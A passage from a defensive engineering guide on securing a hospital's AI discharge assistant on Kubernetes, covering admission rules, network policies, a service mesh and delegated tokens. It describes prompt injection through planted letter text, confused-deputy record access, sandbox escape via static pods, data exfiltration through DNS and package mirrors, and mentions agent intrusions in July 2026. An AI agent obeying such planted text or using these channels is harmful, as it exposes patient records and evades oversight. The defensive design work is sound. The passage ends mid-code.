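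Before any of this, Square tests each rule against valid, invalid, borderline and malformed requests. It also starts a temporary cluster for each new version of the engine and deploys real workloads there. Square publishes no error rates or thresholds for moving a rule forward, so each organisation has to choose its own. The hospital could use these:

| Next step | What to measure first | When to proceed |
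|---|---|---|
| Start warning | Violations in the audit log, by workload, until all seven workloads have been deployed at least once | The engineers can explain every violation |
| Start refusing | Remaining violations, and the engine's response time and errors | No legitimate workload breaks the rule, and a deliberately bad pod triggers a warning |
| Extend to the next environment | Refusals by cause, and Deployments with fewer pods than they should have | Every refusal was intended |

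The deliberately bad pod matters because an empty log can mean that everyone complies or that the rule matches nothing.

During the hospital's warning stage, the engineer who submits a Deployment never sees the warnings, because the rules apply to pods and the API server sends the warnings to the controller that creates the pods. The hospital can write a second version of each rule that checks Deployments and only warns. It can also run the rules on specifications before anyone submits them, which Square planned to do because its developers often learned of a problem only when a deployment failed.

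With ValidatingAdmissionPolicy, the hospital moves a rule through the stages by changing `validationActions` in the binding from `Audit` to `Warn` and then to `Deny`. The rule blocks nothing until it is set to `Deny`. The first two stages avoid disrupting workloads that are already running, so a new namespace such as `discharge` can start with `Deny` before its first deployment and use the stages for rules added later.

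Square also tracks the share of requests that its engine refuses. A sudden rise may come from an intruder, a faulty rule or a misconfigured application. Exceptions at Square proved cumbersome because a developer had to file a ticket and two teams had to approve the change for each environment. A slow process may tempt people to exempt a whole namespace instead, so the hospital should make narrow exceptions easy to request and give each an expiry date.

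### What admission never checks

#### Objects that existed before the rule

A pod created before a rule took effect can violate it for months. Background scans by Kyverno or Gatekeeper partly address this. They periodically compare the objects in the cluster with the current rules and report violations, but someone still has to act on the reports.

A scan has no request to examine, so it can't evaluate rules about who made a change or what the object looked like before. It also misses a pod that starts and finishes between two scans.

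Most of the hospital's rules are built-in admission policies, which the API server evaluates only when a request arrives. The hospital could repeat them in Kyverno for scanning. With seven workloads, it may be simpler to restart every Deployment after introducing a rule:

```
kubectl rollout restart deployment -n discharge
```

Every replacement pod has to pass admission. Kubernetes normally replaces pods gradually, so if the API server refuses a replacement, most or all of the old pods keep running while an engineer fixes the specification. Restarting pods regularly also shows whether an image that passed months ago would still pass.

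#### Pods and commands that bypass the API server

A kubelet can start pods from files on its own node. These static pods mainly run the control plane, as Kubernetes' *Static Pods* explains, because the API server can't create the pod it runs in. Anyone who can write to the directory that holds these files can start a pod this way. If the pod breaks an admission rule, the kubelet runs it anyway but doesn't register it with the API server, so a scan of the cluster's objects won't find it.

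Kubernetes lists static pods among four routes around admission control:

| Route | What an attacker could do | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Static pod files | Run a pod that mounts the node's directories | Switch the feature off where the node doesn't need it |
| The kubelet's own interface | Run commands in any container on the node | Require authentication and restrict access to its port |
| etcd | Read or change any object | Restrict network access and client certificates |
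| The container runtime's socket | Start new containers on the node | Forbid pods from mounting it |

The second route needs particular care because RBAC permission to `get` `nodes/proxy` looks read-only but lets its holder run commands in containers. The Kubernetes audit log also doesn't record direct calls to the kubelet or etcd.

*The Kubernetes kubelet staticPodPath must not enable static pods* (STIG Viewer, 2026) reproduces a hardening rule for US defence systems that rates enabled static pods as a high-severity finding. Many clusters need static pods on control-plane nodes, but the hospital can switch them off on the nodes that run its assistant, where they would mainly be useful to a program that had escaped from the code sandbox.

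#### What a pod does after it starts

Bugwadia argues in *Introducing Nirmata Runtime for Kyverno* that an admission rule checks the specification and has no effect on what the program does later. For example, an approved agent can still request the wrong patient's record. Bugwadia's piece also promotes his company's product for monitoring running pods.

### Load rules from files on the control plane

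Policies that administrators store through the API have two weaknesses. They don't exist until someone creates them, so a new cluster, or one being restored from a backup, can accept requests before its rules are active. Anyone with the right permissions can also delete them, and another policy stored this way can't prevent the deletion, because Kubernetes exempts admission policies and webhook configurations from each other's checks.

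Manifest-based admission control addresses both weaknesses by loading rules from files on the control plane's disk. Kubernetes introduced it as an alpha feature in version 1.36 and moved it to beta in version 1.37.

1. An administrator puts the policies and their bindings in a directory on each machine that runs an API server. Their names must end in `.static.k8s.io`.
2. The administrator enters the directory as `staticManifestsDir` in the file that the API server reads through `--admission-control-config-file`.
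3. The API server loads the rules before it accepts requests. If a file is invalid, the server doesn't start.
4. While running, the server watches the files for changes. If a new version is invalid, it logs the error and keeps the old rules.

Nobody can see or change these rules through the Kubernetes API. They can also apply to admission policies themselves, so the hospital can protect its other rules with a file like this one, adapted from the Kubernetes project's example:

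```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
metadata:
  name: protect-rules.static.k8s.io
spec:
  failurePolicy: Fail
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: ["admissionregistration.k8s.io"]
      apiVersions: ["*"]
      operations: ["UPDATE", "DELETE"]
      resources:
      - validatingadmissionpolicies
      - validatingadmissionpolicybindings
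      - mutatingadmissionpolicies
      - mutatingadmissionpolicybindings
      - validatingwebhookconfigurations
      - mutatingwebhookconfigurations
  validations:
  - expression: >-
      !has(oldObject.metadata.labels) ||
      !('hospital.example/protected' in oldObject.metadata.labels)
    message: "nobody may change a protected rule through the API"
---
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
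kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicyBinding
metadata:
  name: protect-rules.static.k8s.io
spec:
  policyName: protect-rules.static.k8s.io
  validationActions: ["Deny"]
```

The expression reads the stored version of the object, so an administrator can't bypass the policy by removing the label first. If Kyverno needs to update its own webhook configuration, the policy needs an exception for Kyverno's service account. The policy doesn't cover Kyverno's signature rule or the list of approved images, because they belong to other API groups. The hospital has to add them to the policy, or someone could leave the webhook in place and delete the rule it enforces.

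#### What the files cannot express

The API server has to be able to apply these rules before the rest of the cluster is running, so they can't depend on anything stored there. Kubernetes' *Manifest-Based Admission Control* lists the restrictions, which affect the hospital's rules differently:

| Rule | Can it go in a file? |
|---|---|
| Account, label and sandbox rules | Yes, as they are |
| Allowlist for the agent that operates the cluster | Yes, and it can then also stop the agent from deleting admission policies |
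| Approved images for each service account | Only with the list written into the rule, because files can't use parameter objects |
| Kyverno's signature check | Not while Kyverno runs as a service inside the cluster, because files can only refer to a webhook by a fixed web address |

Each API server reads its own files, and Kubernetes doesn't synchronise them. If one of three servers has an outdated file, requests to that server aren't checked against the newer rule. Each server reports a hash of its files as a metric, so the hospital can raise an alert when the hashes differ. *KEP-5793*, the Kubernetes design proposal, also lists the drawback that users can't look up which file-based rules exist, so they may struggle to find out why the API server refused a request.

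The same proposal requires at least two releases of stable production use before the feature can become stable. A related setting must stay adjustable for three releases or twelve months after version 1.37, which suggests it will remain adjustable until at least the second half of 2027.

#### Managed clusters

The feature requires access to the API server's start-up options and to files on the control plane's machines. On a managed cluster, the provider controls both. The large providers don't appear to have announced a way for customers to supply these files, so a hospital on a managed cluster should ask its provider before planning around the feature.

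Without it, the hospital can limit write access to the `admissionregistration.k8s.io` group to a few people and raise an alert whenever anyone changes or deletes a policy. A deployment tool can restore deleted policies from a repository, but a forbidden pod could start first. The hospital's own administrators could still switch the rules off, and the alert would come only afterwards.

### The policy engine as a target

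An admission webhook is a network service that reads data submitted by others, and it often runs with broad permissions. In March 2025, security researchers disclosed a flaw in the webhook of ingress-nginx, a widely used program that routes outside web traffic to services in a cluster. The flaw, CVE-2025-1974, had a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. An attacker who could reach the webhook from the pod network could run code in the program without logging in. By default the program could read every Secret in the cluster, so the attacker could too.

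Versions 1.11.5 and 1.12.1 fixed the flaw, and administrators who couldn't upgrade at once could switch off the webhook. According to Last Week in Kubernetes Development's *Week Ending March 15, 2026* (2026), maintenance of ingress-nginx was due to end on 31 March 2026. Administrators who still use it should move to a maintained alternative, because newly discovered flaws may not be fixed.

Kyverno's webhook would be exposed in a similar way if the code sandbox could connect to it. Only the API server needs that connection, so a network policy on Kyverno's namespace should block every other caller from the webhook's port. If the API server's address is outside the pod network, as it often is, the policy has to list that address instead of selecting a pod by label. The API server can also present credentials to a webhook, but this helps only if the policy engine checks them.

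The webhook's configuration needs as much protection as the engine. Anyone who can edit it can redirect the API server's admission requests to their own server, which would receive every pod specification and could approve all of them. Through a mutating webhook, that server could also add a container to every new pod. The Kubernetes project therefore advises administrators to limit who can edit these configurations and who can create or change anything in the engine's namespace. The hospital should also reduce the permissions of Kyverno's service account, since Kyverno doesn't need to read Secrets in other namespaces to check signatures.

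## Restrict traffic between pods and out of the cluster

Until the hospital restricts the network, the code sandbox can connect to the records server, the billing software and any address on the internet. Network policies can block these connections, and a service mesh can also verify which service is calling.

### Refuse everything, then add the six connections

A pod accepts and opens any connection until a NetworkPolicy selects it. Kubernetes treats the two directions separately. Once a policy covers a pod's outgoing traffic, the pod can open only the connections that some policy lists, and the same goes for incoming traffic. The hospital therefore starts with a policy that covers both directions and lists nothing:

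```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: refuse-all
  namespace: discharge
spec:
  podSelector: {}
  policyTypes: ["Ingress", "Egress"]
```

The empty `podSelector` matches every pod in `discharge`, including any that engineers add later.

Each connection now needs permission at both ends, in the caller's egress rules and in the called pod's ingress rules. The six permitted pairs therefore take 12 entries. Replies on a permitted connection need none. The assistant also needs a few connections outside the six pairs:

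| Workload | Accepts connections from | Opens connections to |
|---|---|---|
| Front end | Doctors' browsers | Agent, DNS |
| Agent | Front end | Model server, tool gateway, DNS |
| Model server | Agent | Nothing |
| Tool gateway | Agent | Records server, search index, code sandbox, DNS |
| Records server | Tool gateway | Patient database, API server, DNS |
| Search index | Tool gateway | Nothing |
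| Code sandbox | Tool gateway | Nothing |

Only the four workloads that open connections need DNS. Without it, the agent could not find the model server's address, even though it is allowed to connect to that address. The records server needs access to the API server because it checks tokens through TokenReview.

The entries for browsers and the API server need testing on the actual cluster. Browser traffic may arrive with the address of a load balancer instead of the doctor's computer. Pods usually reach the API server through an internal address that the cluster rewrites to an external one. The Kubernetes documentation doesn't specify whether a plugin applies address rules before or after this rewriting.

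The tool gateway has the longest list of pods to call. Assuming that all seven workloads listen on port 8080, its policy is:

```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: tool-gateway
  namespace: discharge
spec:
  podSelector:
    matchLabels: {app: tool-gateway}
  policyTypes: ["Ingress", "Egress"]
  ingress:
  - from:
    - podSelector:
        matchLabels: {app: agent}
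    ports:
    - {protocol: TCP, port: 8080}
  egress:
  - to:
    - podSelector:
        matchExpressions:
        - key: app
          operator: In
          values: [records-server, search-index, code-sandbox]
    ports:
    - {protocol: TCP, port: 8080}
  - to:
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels: {kubernetes.io/metadata.name: kube-system}
      podSelector:
        matchLabels: {k8s-app: kube-dns}
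    ports:
    - {protocol: UDP, port: 53}
    - {protocol: TCP, port: 53}
```

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `namespace` | The policy can select pods only in this namespace |
| `spec.podSelector` | The pods whose traffic the policy restricts |
| `policyTypes` | The directions it restricts |
| `ingress.from` | Who may connect; a `podSelector` alone means pods in the same namespace |
| `egress.to` | Where the gateway may connect |
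| `ports` | The protocol and port on the called pod; without this field, every port is open |

In the DNS rule, `namespaceSelector` and `podSelector` belong to one list entry, so a pod has to match both. A hyphen in front of `podSelector` would make them separate entries, and a pod would need to match only one. The gateway could then reach port 53 on every pod in `kube-system` and on any pod in `discharge` labelled `kube-dns`. `kubectl describe networkpolicy` shows how Kubernetes parsed the file.

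The hospital should create its policies before the workloads, because a plugin may take some time to apply a new policy, and a pod that starts in the meantime can run unprotected. The plugin also determines whether open connections close when someone later tightens a policy. Restarting the affected pods closes those connections.

### What a network policy cannot check

Some network plugins do not enforce network policies. Virtuozzo's *Using network policies in Kubernetes* gives the example of Flannel, the default plugin on Virtuozzo clusters up to Kubernetes 1.29. The quickest way to check whether a plugin enforces a policy is to try a connection that the policy forbids.

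A network policy matches traffic by labels, addresses and ports, none of which proves who is calling. The hospital's admission rule makes the `app` label trustworthy, but a pod might still forge its source address. Cilium, a widely used network plugin, blocks forged addresses by default. *Cilium 1.20* (Vibert and Chaiehloudj, 2026) reports that the July release lets individual pods opt out of this check if an annotation on their namespace permits it. The hospital should therefore restrict who can edit namespace annotations.

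Network policies also do not restrict which requests a caller can send over an allowed connection. The agent is allowed to connect to port 8080 on the model server, so it can send any request there, including one to load a different model if the interface for loading models is still on.

Pods that use their node's own network, as monitoring programs often do, can bypass the network policies. Kubernetes does not define how policies treat such pods, and most plugins handle their traffic as if it came from the node, which may always connect to the pods it runs. With those plugins, an attacker who takes over a monitoring pod on the records server's node can reach the records server regardless of its policy. Pod Security Admission forbids host networking in `discharge`, but the monitoring pod would be in another namespace.

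Even a policy that denies all traffic is only certain to block TCP, UDP and SCTP. Some plugins may allow ICMP, the protocol behind `ping`, which can carry small amounts of data. The policy format has no option for logging blocked connections, so any log has to come from the plugin.

### Rules that a namespace cannot loosen

Network policies only add permissions. If an engineer creates one in `discharge` that allows all outgoing traffic, no other NetworkPolicy can take that permission away. A newer type, ClusterNetworkPolicy, gives the cluster's administrators rules that take precedence. Google Cloud's *Configure cluster network policies* describes the order of evaluation:

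1. The plugin starts with the rules in the Admin tier, lowest priority number first. `Accept` and `Deny` are final, while `Pass` leaves the decision to the next tier.
2. It then applies the ordinary network policies.
3. Rules in the Baseline tier serve as defaults, which ordinary policies can override.

An Admin rule that denies all outgoing traffic from the code sandbox would apply no matter what engineers write in `discharge`. Nothing they write there could override an `Accept` rule either. One of Google's examples accepts DNS traffic from every pod in the cluster. If that rule had a lower priority number than the hospital's denial, it would take precedence, and the sandbox could look up names despite the denial.

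The type is still in alpha, so its developers may remove it or change it incompatibly (Network Policy API, *Versioning*). They created it by merging two very similar types, AdminNetworkPolicy and BaselineAdminNetworkPolicy (Network Policy API, *API update for v1alpha2*, 2025). Seetharaman (2026), in *[ANNOUNCE] Network Policy API v0.2.0 released*, announced the June release and expected a beta around KubeCon in November.

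| Product | Support |
|---|---|
| Calico, Kube-OVN | By June 2026 |
| Cilium | Since version 1.20, July 2026 |
| Google Kubernetes Engine | In preview since August 2026, for version 1.36 and later |
| OpenShift 4.22 | Documentation still covers the older AdminNetworkPolicy |

The entry for Google's service comes from Mitchell (2026), *Google adds cluster-wide network policy to GKE preview*, and the OpenShift entry comes from Red Hat's *AdminNetworkPolicy [policy.networking.k8s.io/v1alpha1]*. The Network Policy API reference notes that the new type's pod and namespace selectors exclude pods on the host's network, so the gap around host networking remains.

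Until the type is stable, the hospital should use it only as an extra layer. The hospital's main protection against a loosened policy is to let very few people and programs write NetworkPolicy objects in `discharge`.

### Allow outside services by host name

Suppose the hospital replaces its own model with one from a commercial provider at `api.provider.example`. An ordinary network policy accepts only address ranges for outside services, and the provider may change its addresses at any time. Several plugins therefore accept host names. Cilium handles them in these steps:

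1. The agent looks up the provider's name. Cilium redirects the lookup to a DNS proxy on the node.
2. The proxy checks the name against a list of permitted lookups and forwards the request to the cluster's DNS service.
3. When the answer arrives, Cilium stores the addresses and permits the agent to connect to them.
4. The agent opens the connection. Cilium compares only the address and port with the stored ones.

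A policy for this has one rule for the connection and one for the lookup:

```yaml
apiVersion: cilium.io/v2
kind: CiliumNetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: agent-to-provider
  namespace: discharge
spec:
  endpointSelector:
    matchLabels: {app: agent}
  egress:
  - toFQDNs:
    - matchName: api.provider.example
    toPorts:
    - ports: [{port: "443", protocol: TCP}]
  - toEndpoints:
    - matchLabels:
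        k8s:io.kubernetes.pod.namespace: kube-system
        k8s-app: kube-dns
    toPorts:
    - ports: [{port: "53", protocol: ANY}]
      rules:
        dns:
        - matchName: api.provider.example
        - matchPattern: "*.discharge.svc.cluster.local"
```

The hospital would have to remove the DNS entry from the agent's ordinary policy. Permissions from separate policies combine, so the older entry could otherwise still allow every lookup.

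Host-name rules are ultimately enforced by address, so they share all the limitations of address rules, as Cilium's *Layer 3 Policies* points out. The most serious limitation arises when many services share an address. Google Cloud's *Control Pod egress traffic using FQDN network policies* warns that a rule allowing traffic to one Google Cloud API also allows traffic to the others, because Google serves them from a common address range. Podala Narasimha gives a sample policy for Google's service that is meant to limit an agent to its model endpoint, which is also a Google Cloud API. If that endpoint uses the common range, the agent could also reach Google's file storage, including storage that an attacker rents.

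| | Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Requires | Azure's Cilium-based network plugin and a paid add-on | GKE Dataplane V2 |
| Capacity | Pods may slow down above 1,000 requests a second | 50 addresses per policy, and a quota of 100 per host name |
| Names | No Kubernetes service names and no bare `*` | `*.example.com` covers `api.example.com` but not `eu.api.example.com` |
| Other limits | Possible lookup failures in images based on Alpine Linux | Incompatible with Google's own service mesh |

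The Azure limits come from Microsoft. Podala Narasimha gives Google's limit as 50 addresses per name, but Google's documentation applies that figure to the whole policy. A provider that rotates through a large pool of addresses could exceed that limit. The standard plugin on Amazon's managed service does not support host names in network policies, so an organisation needs Cilium or a proxy that all outgoing traffic must pass through.

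When a network policy blocks a connection, the request can time out as if the provider were slow. In Cilium's *Locking Down External Access with DNS-Based Policies*, a request to a permitted GitHub host succeeds, but a request to another GitHub host times out after five seconds. On Google's service, the same can happen with a permitted host, because the plugin rejects new connections to an address whose DNS record has expired. The agent should look the name up again instead of keeping the address in memory.

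### Channels that an allowlist leaves open

An attacker can send data out through DNS without opening any forbidden connection. A program looks up `penicillin-allergy.attacker.example`, and the cluster's DNS service forwards the query, which eventually reaches the attacker's name server. The attacker then has the data, whatever answer comes back. Google's host-name policies allow all lookups. Podala Narasimha's sample policy for Cilium does too, because its lookup rule contains the pattern `*`. The policy above permits only lookups of the provider's name and names inside `discharge`, and the code sandbox has no DNS access.

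A permitted model provider is a wider channel for leaking data. The hospital's contract can cover the patient data in ordinary requests, but the provider's other customers use the same address. If the provider accepts file uploads, an attacker could plant text that includes their access key and get the agent to upload a record to their account. The network rule would allow the upload because it goes to the permitted address.

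The hospital can guard against it by sending all model requests through a proxy that removes any key in the request and adds the hospital's own. Podala Narasimha recommends private connections to the provider and, on Google Cloud, a control that limits where data can go even when the credentials are valid.

A package mirror is a server inside the organisation's network that downloads software libraries from the internet and keeps copies for internal use. Because it is internal, it is easy to overlook as a route out of the cluster. If the hospital let the code sandbox install libraries from a mirror, the sandbox would still have no direct connection to the internet, but the mirror would. A program in the sandbox could hide data in the name of a library, which the mirror would send out when it requested that library, or exploit a flaw in the mirror to use its connection. If several sandboxes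 can upload to the same mirror, programs in them can also use it to exchange messages. A package mirror played a part in the July 2026 intrusions by OpenAI's agents, which a later section examines. The hospital's sandbox needs only a few libraries for calculations, so engineers can build them into its image instead of using a mirror.

### Add proven identity with a service mesh

A service mesh places a proxy at each end of a connection. In Istio, a widely used mesh, each pod's proxy exchanges the pod's service account token for a certificate containing the pod's SPIFFE ID, as the article *Agent Identity and Access Management* from the mesh vendor Solo.io explains. When the agent calls the model server, the two proxies use these certificates to set up mutual TLS, which encrypts the connection and proves the caller's service account to the model server's proxy.

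The proxy can compare this identity and the request with a rule:

```yaml
apiVersion: security.istio.io/v1
kind: PeerAuthentication
metadata:
  name: require-mutual-tls
  namespace: discharge
spec:
  mtls: {mode: STRICT}
---
apiVersion: security.istio.io/v1
kind: AuthorizationPolicy
metadata:
  name: model-server
  namespace: discharge
spec:
  selector:
    matchLabels: {app: model-server}
  action: ALLOW
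  rules:
  - from:
    - source:
        principals: ["hospital.example/ns/discharge/sa/agent"]
    to:
    - operation:
        methods: ["POST"]
        paths: ["/v1/chat/completions"]
```

The PeerAuthentication object makes the proxies reject unencrypted connections, which Istio otherwise accepts. Browsers have no mesh certificate, so the front end needs an exception. The AuthorizationPolicy lets the agent's service account send requests to one path and refuses everything else, including requests to load a new model. Every other service that receives calls needs a similar rule. An AuthorizationPolicy with an empty `spec` refuses requests to any meshed workload that has no rule of its own.

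The called service's proxy has to enforce these rules, because code in the calling pod may be able to bypass that pod's proxy. The rules also cannot distinguish between the agent's replicas or sessions, because they share one service account.

#### Sidecar proxies and ambient mode

In Istio's sidecar mode, every pod gets its own proxy container. In ambient mode, one proxy on each node, called ztunnel, handles mutual TLS for all the pods there. Ztunnel cannot parse HTTP requests, so rules on methods and paths need an additional proxy, called a waypoint.

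| | Sidecar mode | Ambient mode |
|---|---|---|
| Change to each pod | An extra container | None |
| Private keys | In the pod | On the node, for all its pods |
| Rules on service accounts | Pod's proxy | Node's proxy |
| Rules on methods and paths | Pod's proxy | Waypoint |
| What network policies must allow | The real caller and port | Port 15008 for all mesh traffic; with a waypoint, the waypoint is the caller |

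Ambient mode has been stable within a single cluster since late 2024. Its support for several clusters on separate networks reached beta with Istio 1.29 in February (Meira and Krinkin, 2026, *Ambient multi-network multicluster support is now Beta*). Istio's support for agentgateway, a proxy built for agents' tool calls, is still experimental (CNCF, 2026, *Istio brings future ready service mesh to the AI era*). Cilium has also adopted ztunnel, as a beta feature.

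The overhead depends on the number of proxies and the traffic. With two agent pods and one pod for each other workload, the hospital would run up to eight sidecars, or three node proxies plus any waypoints on a three-node cluster. Each proxy usually adds milliseconds to a call, while a model takes seconds to write a draft, so doctors are unlikely to notice the delay in either mode. Memory may matter more on a cluster with hundreds of small pods. An organisation with such a cluster should measure memory use and the latency of the slowest 1% of calls with its own traffic, once without the mesh and once in each mode.

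The hospital chooses sidecars because it wants rules on paths, and because its network policies can then keep naming the real caller. This choice requires changes to the rules it already has:

- The restricted security level forbids the network privileges that Istio's usual set-up container needs. The hospital has to install Istio's node plugin, which redirects the traffic from outside the pod.
- The admission rules on images and on `args` need an exception for the exact proxy image.
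- Each proxy needs a token for Istio's certificate authority, and a network rule that lets it reach DNS and Istio's control plane.

The code sandbox has no sidecar because model-written code might read the proxy's token, so the gateway calls the sandbox without mutual TLS. Cilium can encrypt traffic between nodes, but not between pods on the same node. The hospital could instead add only the sandbox to the mesh in ambient mode, which keeps the keys outside the pod. It should first test whether this works with the sandbox's isolated runtime.

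### Two calls through both layers

Suppose the agent asks the model server for the next step of a draft.

1. The agent looks up the model server's address, which its network policy permits.
2. Its proxy opens a connection to port 8080 on the model server's pod. The agent's egress rule and the model server's ingress rule both permit this.
3. The two proxies set up mutual TLS, and the model server's proxy reads the agent's identity from the certificate.
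4. The request is a `POST` to `/v1/chat/completions`, so the proxy's rule matches and the request goes through.

Cilium's observation tool, Hubble, can log the network decision. With invented pod names, the entry for the agent's side looks like this:

```
discharge/agent-6c9f7d5b84-x2kqm:40218 -> discharge/model-server-7d4b9c6f58-m8tzp:8080
  policy-verdict:L3-L4 EGRESS ALLOWED BY agent (NetworkPolicy) (TCP Flags: SYN)
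```

If access logging is on, the model server's proxy records the method, path and status code 200. The hospital should add the caller's identity to the log format, because Istio leaves it out by default. If the agent had requested the path for loading a model, the network entry would have been the same, but the proxy would have returned error 403.

Now a program in the code sandbox tries to read a patient's record. It cannot look up the records server's name, so it tries the pod's address directly. The sandbox has no egress rule for that address, and Cilium drops the first packet on the sandbox's node:

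```
discharge/code-sandbox-5f8c7b9d46-q4wvn:51320 -> discharge/records-server-66d5c8f7b9-t2hxr:8080
  policy-verdict:none EGRESS DENIED (TCP Flags: SYN)
```

The entry doesn't include a policy name because no policy lists this connection. The program gets no error message and waits until it times out. The packet never reaches the records server or its proxy, so the attempt doesn't appear in the logs of either.

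If someone removed these protections one after another, the call would fail at a later point each time:

| Protection removed | What refuses the call | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| None | The sandbox's egress rules | `EGRESS DENIED` in Hubble |
| Egress isolation of the sandbox | The records server's ingress rules | `INGRESS DENIED` in Hubble |
| Ingress isolation of the records server as well | The records server's proxy, because the sandbox has no certificate | A closed connection with no request, marked `filter_chain_not_found` |
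| The mesh as well | The records server's token check | Error 401 in the records server's own log |

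## Authorise tool calls made on a user's behalf

When the tool gateway asks the records server for Mrs B's lab results, its certificate proves the gateway's identity but not which doctor it is acting for. Schneider notes in *Why MCP security is different* that MCP does not by itself pass the user's identity to the tool server.

### The confused deputy

Like the flawed StatefulSet controller, the agent can become a confused deputy and use its own authority for someone who lacks it. Suppose the agent's account is allowed to read every inpatient's record because the agent drafts summaries for all wards. A clerk who isn't allowed to open any record asks the agent to summarise a neighbour's stay. The agent's request is genuine and its rights cover the record, so the clerk gets to read it. Text planted in a letter works the same way, except that it lets the letter's author use the agent's rights.

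In Help Net Security's interview *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Vinay Thakker of KloudStax rules out letting an agent log in as its user, because the agent would inherit everything the user can reach and nobody could tell the two apart in the logs. He would let an agent that works for the whole business, such as one that sorts support tickets, run under only its own identity. An agent that does a task for one person also needs its own identity, but each request should identify that person too, and the agent may do only what both are allowed to do. The discharge assistant works for one doctor at a time, so its calls need both its own identity and the doctor's.

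### Trade two tokens for one

The standard for combining them is RFC 8693 of January 2020, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues. It covers impersonation, where the new token identifies only the user, and delegation, where it also identifies whoever is acting for the user. The hospital uses delegation. Suppose Dr Osei treats Mr A:

1. Dr Osei logs in through the hospital's identity provider, the system that verifies staff and issues their tokens. She opens Mr A's file and asks for a summary.
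2. The front end obtains a token that identifies Dr Osei and Mr A, with the agent as its audience, and sends it to the agent with the request.
3. The agent sends this token to the identity provider together with its own service account token.
4. The identity provider verifies both and returns a new token for the tool gateway. The subject field, `sub`, contains Dr Osei and the actor field, `act`, contains the agent.
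5. The agent calls the gateway with the new token. The gateway checks it and trades it for a similar token that only the records server accepts.
6. The records server looks up what Dr Osei may do and what the agent may do. It permits the call if both may make it.

In the third step, the agent's request contains these fields:

```
grant_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
subject_token=<Dr Osei's token>
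subject_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
actor_token=<the agent's service account token>
actor_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:jwt
resource=https://tools.hospital.example/mcp
scope=record:read draft:save
```

The token that finally reaches the records server decodes to:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.hospital.example",
  "sub": "dr.osei",
  "act": {"sub": "system:serviceaccount:discharge:agent"},
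  "aud": "records-server",
  "scope": "record:read",
  "patient": "P-1041",
  "iat": 1791363600,
  "exp": 1791363660
}
```

The hospital added the `patient` field itself. The identity provider has to copy it unchanged through every exchange. Otherwise, the agent could trade a token that covers Mr A for one that covers Mrs B. Deleting the agent's pod does not cancel the token, because the identity provider signed it, not the API server, so the token lasts only one minute.

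The exchanged token replaces the service account token that the agent previously sent to the gateway. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) says a client may send a tool server only tokens issued by that server's authorisation server, which here is the identity provider. The agent's service account token now needs the identity provider as its audience, and the front end, agent and gateway each need a network rule that lets them reach the identity provider. Some identity providers support only part of RFC 8693, so the hospital should test whether its own accepts actor tokens.

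### Two doctors with one patient each

Dr Osei treats Mr A, and Dr Lind treats Mrs B. The agent may read records and save drafts for any inpatient, but may not change prescriptions. In a session that Dr Osei starts for Mr A, the records server decides as follows:

| Request | May Dr Osei? | May the agent? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read Mr A's lab results | Yes | Yes | Permitted |
| Save a draft for Mr A | Yes | Yes | Permitted |
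| Read Mrs B's lab results | No | Yes | Refused |
| Change Mr A's prescription | Yes | No | Refused |

Dr Lind's session gives the mirror image, although the same agent pod may be serving both doctors.

The result depends on how narrow the doctors' rights are. Suppose Dr Lind covers both wards at night and may open either record. While the agent is drafting a summary for Mrs B at her request, a planted line leads it to request Mr A's results. Both Dr Lind and the agent may read them, so a check of both sets of rights permits the call. The `patient` field closes this gap because it records Dr Lind's choice of Mrs B, made before the model read anything. Many hospitals give doctors wide access for emergencies, and there the field matters more than the comparison of rights.

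### Red Hat's demonstration

Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026) describes a working demonstration on OpenShift in which certificates with SPIFFE IDs identify the calling service, and tokens identify the user and the agent. Someone who steals a token still lacks the certificate. A compromised service cannot forge a token, but it could use the tokens that pass through it, which is a good reason to keep them short-lived.

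A proxy called AuthBridge handles the exchange without involving the agent service's code. It intercepts each request to the agent service, sends the user's login token to the identity provider Keycloak, and replaces it with the token Keycloak returns. The hospital could protect the agent's service account token the same way, by mounting it only in the proxy's container. An agent that followed a planted instruction to read a local file would then not find the token.

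Another component, Kagenti, discovers newly deployed agents and lists them so that users can choose one from a menu. Deployment alone gives an agent no rights. Those come from a Rego policy that assigns departments to agents by name:

| Agent | Departments it may read | What Alice, from engineering and finance, can read through it |
|---|---|---|
| `summarizer-tech` | Finance, engineering | Finance, engineering |
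| `summarizer-hr` | HR | Nothing |
| `summarizer-everything` | None, until someone adds it to the policy | Nothing |

A rule based on names is only as reliable as the control over who may use them. Kagenti can bind an agent to a SPIFFE identity. Without that binding, someone might deploy a different program as `summarizer-hr`. Red Hat presents the whole system as a demonstration, not a supported product. It also leaves for later what it calls the last mile, where a storage service or code-hosting site doesn't understand these tokens and needs its own kind of credential. The hospital has the same gap behind its records server, which opens the patient database under its own account. The records server has to check which doctor each read is for because the database can't.

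Red Hat's sample token has the agent in `sub` and the user in `act`, while Podala Narasimha puts the user in `sub` and the agent in `act`, as RFC 8693 does. A records server that expected one order and received the other would look up the agent as if it were a doctor. McGuinness (2026) observes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a draft submitted to the IETF in April, that existing standards define no consistent way to represent who acts for whom across token types. The hospital should therefore document which order it uses and refuse any token with a service account in `sub`.

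### What the tool gateway checks

The gateway can refuse a call before it reaches any tool server. In Podala Narasimha's design, the gateway sends the agent, user, tool and arguments for each call to a policy engine.

| Check | Where the gateway finds it | Example of a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | The certificate and the `act` field, which must match | The front end calls a tool directly |
| User | The `sub` field | A clerk asks for a summary |
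| Tool | The request | The agent calls a tool that deletes letters |
| Arguments | The request, compared with the token | The agent asks for Mrs B's record in a session for Mr A |

Many gateways can restrict agents to a list of permitted tools. In the hospital such a list has to include `read_record`, because no summary is possible without it, and the same tool reads Mr A's record and Mrs B's. The harm is in the argument. This Rego rule covers all four checks for the two tools that handle patient files:

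```rego
package hospital.tools

import rego.v1

default allow := false

allow if {
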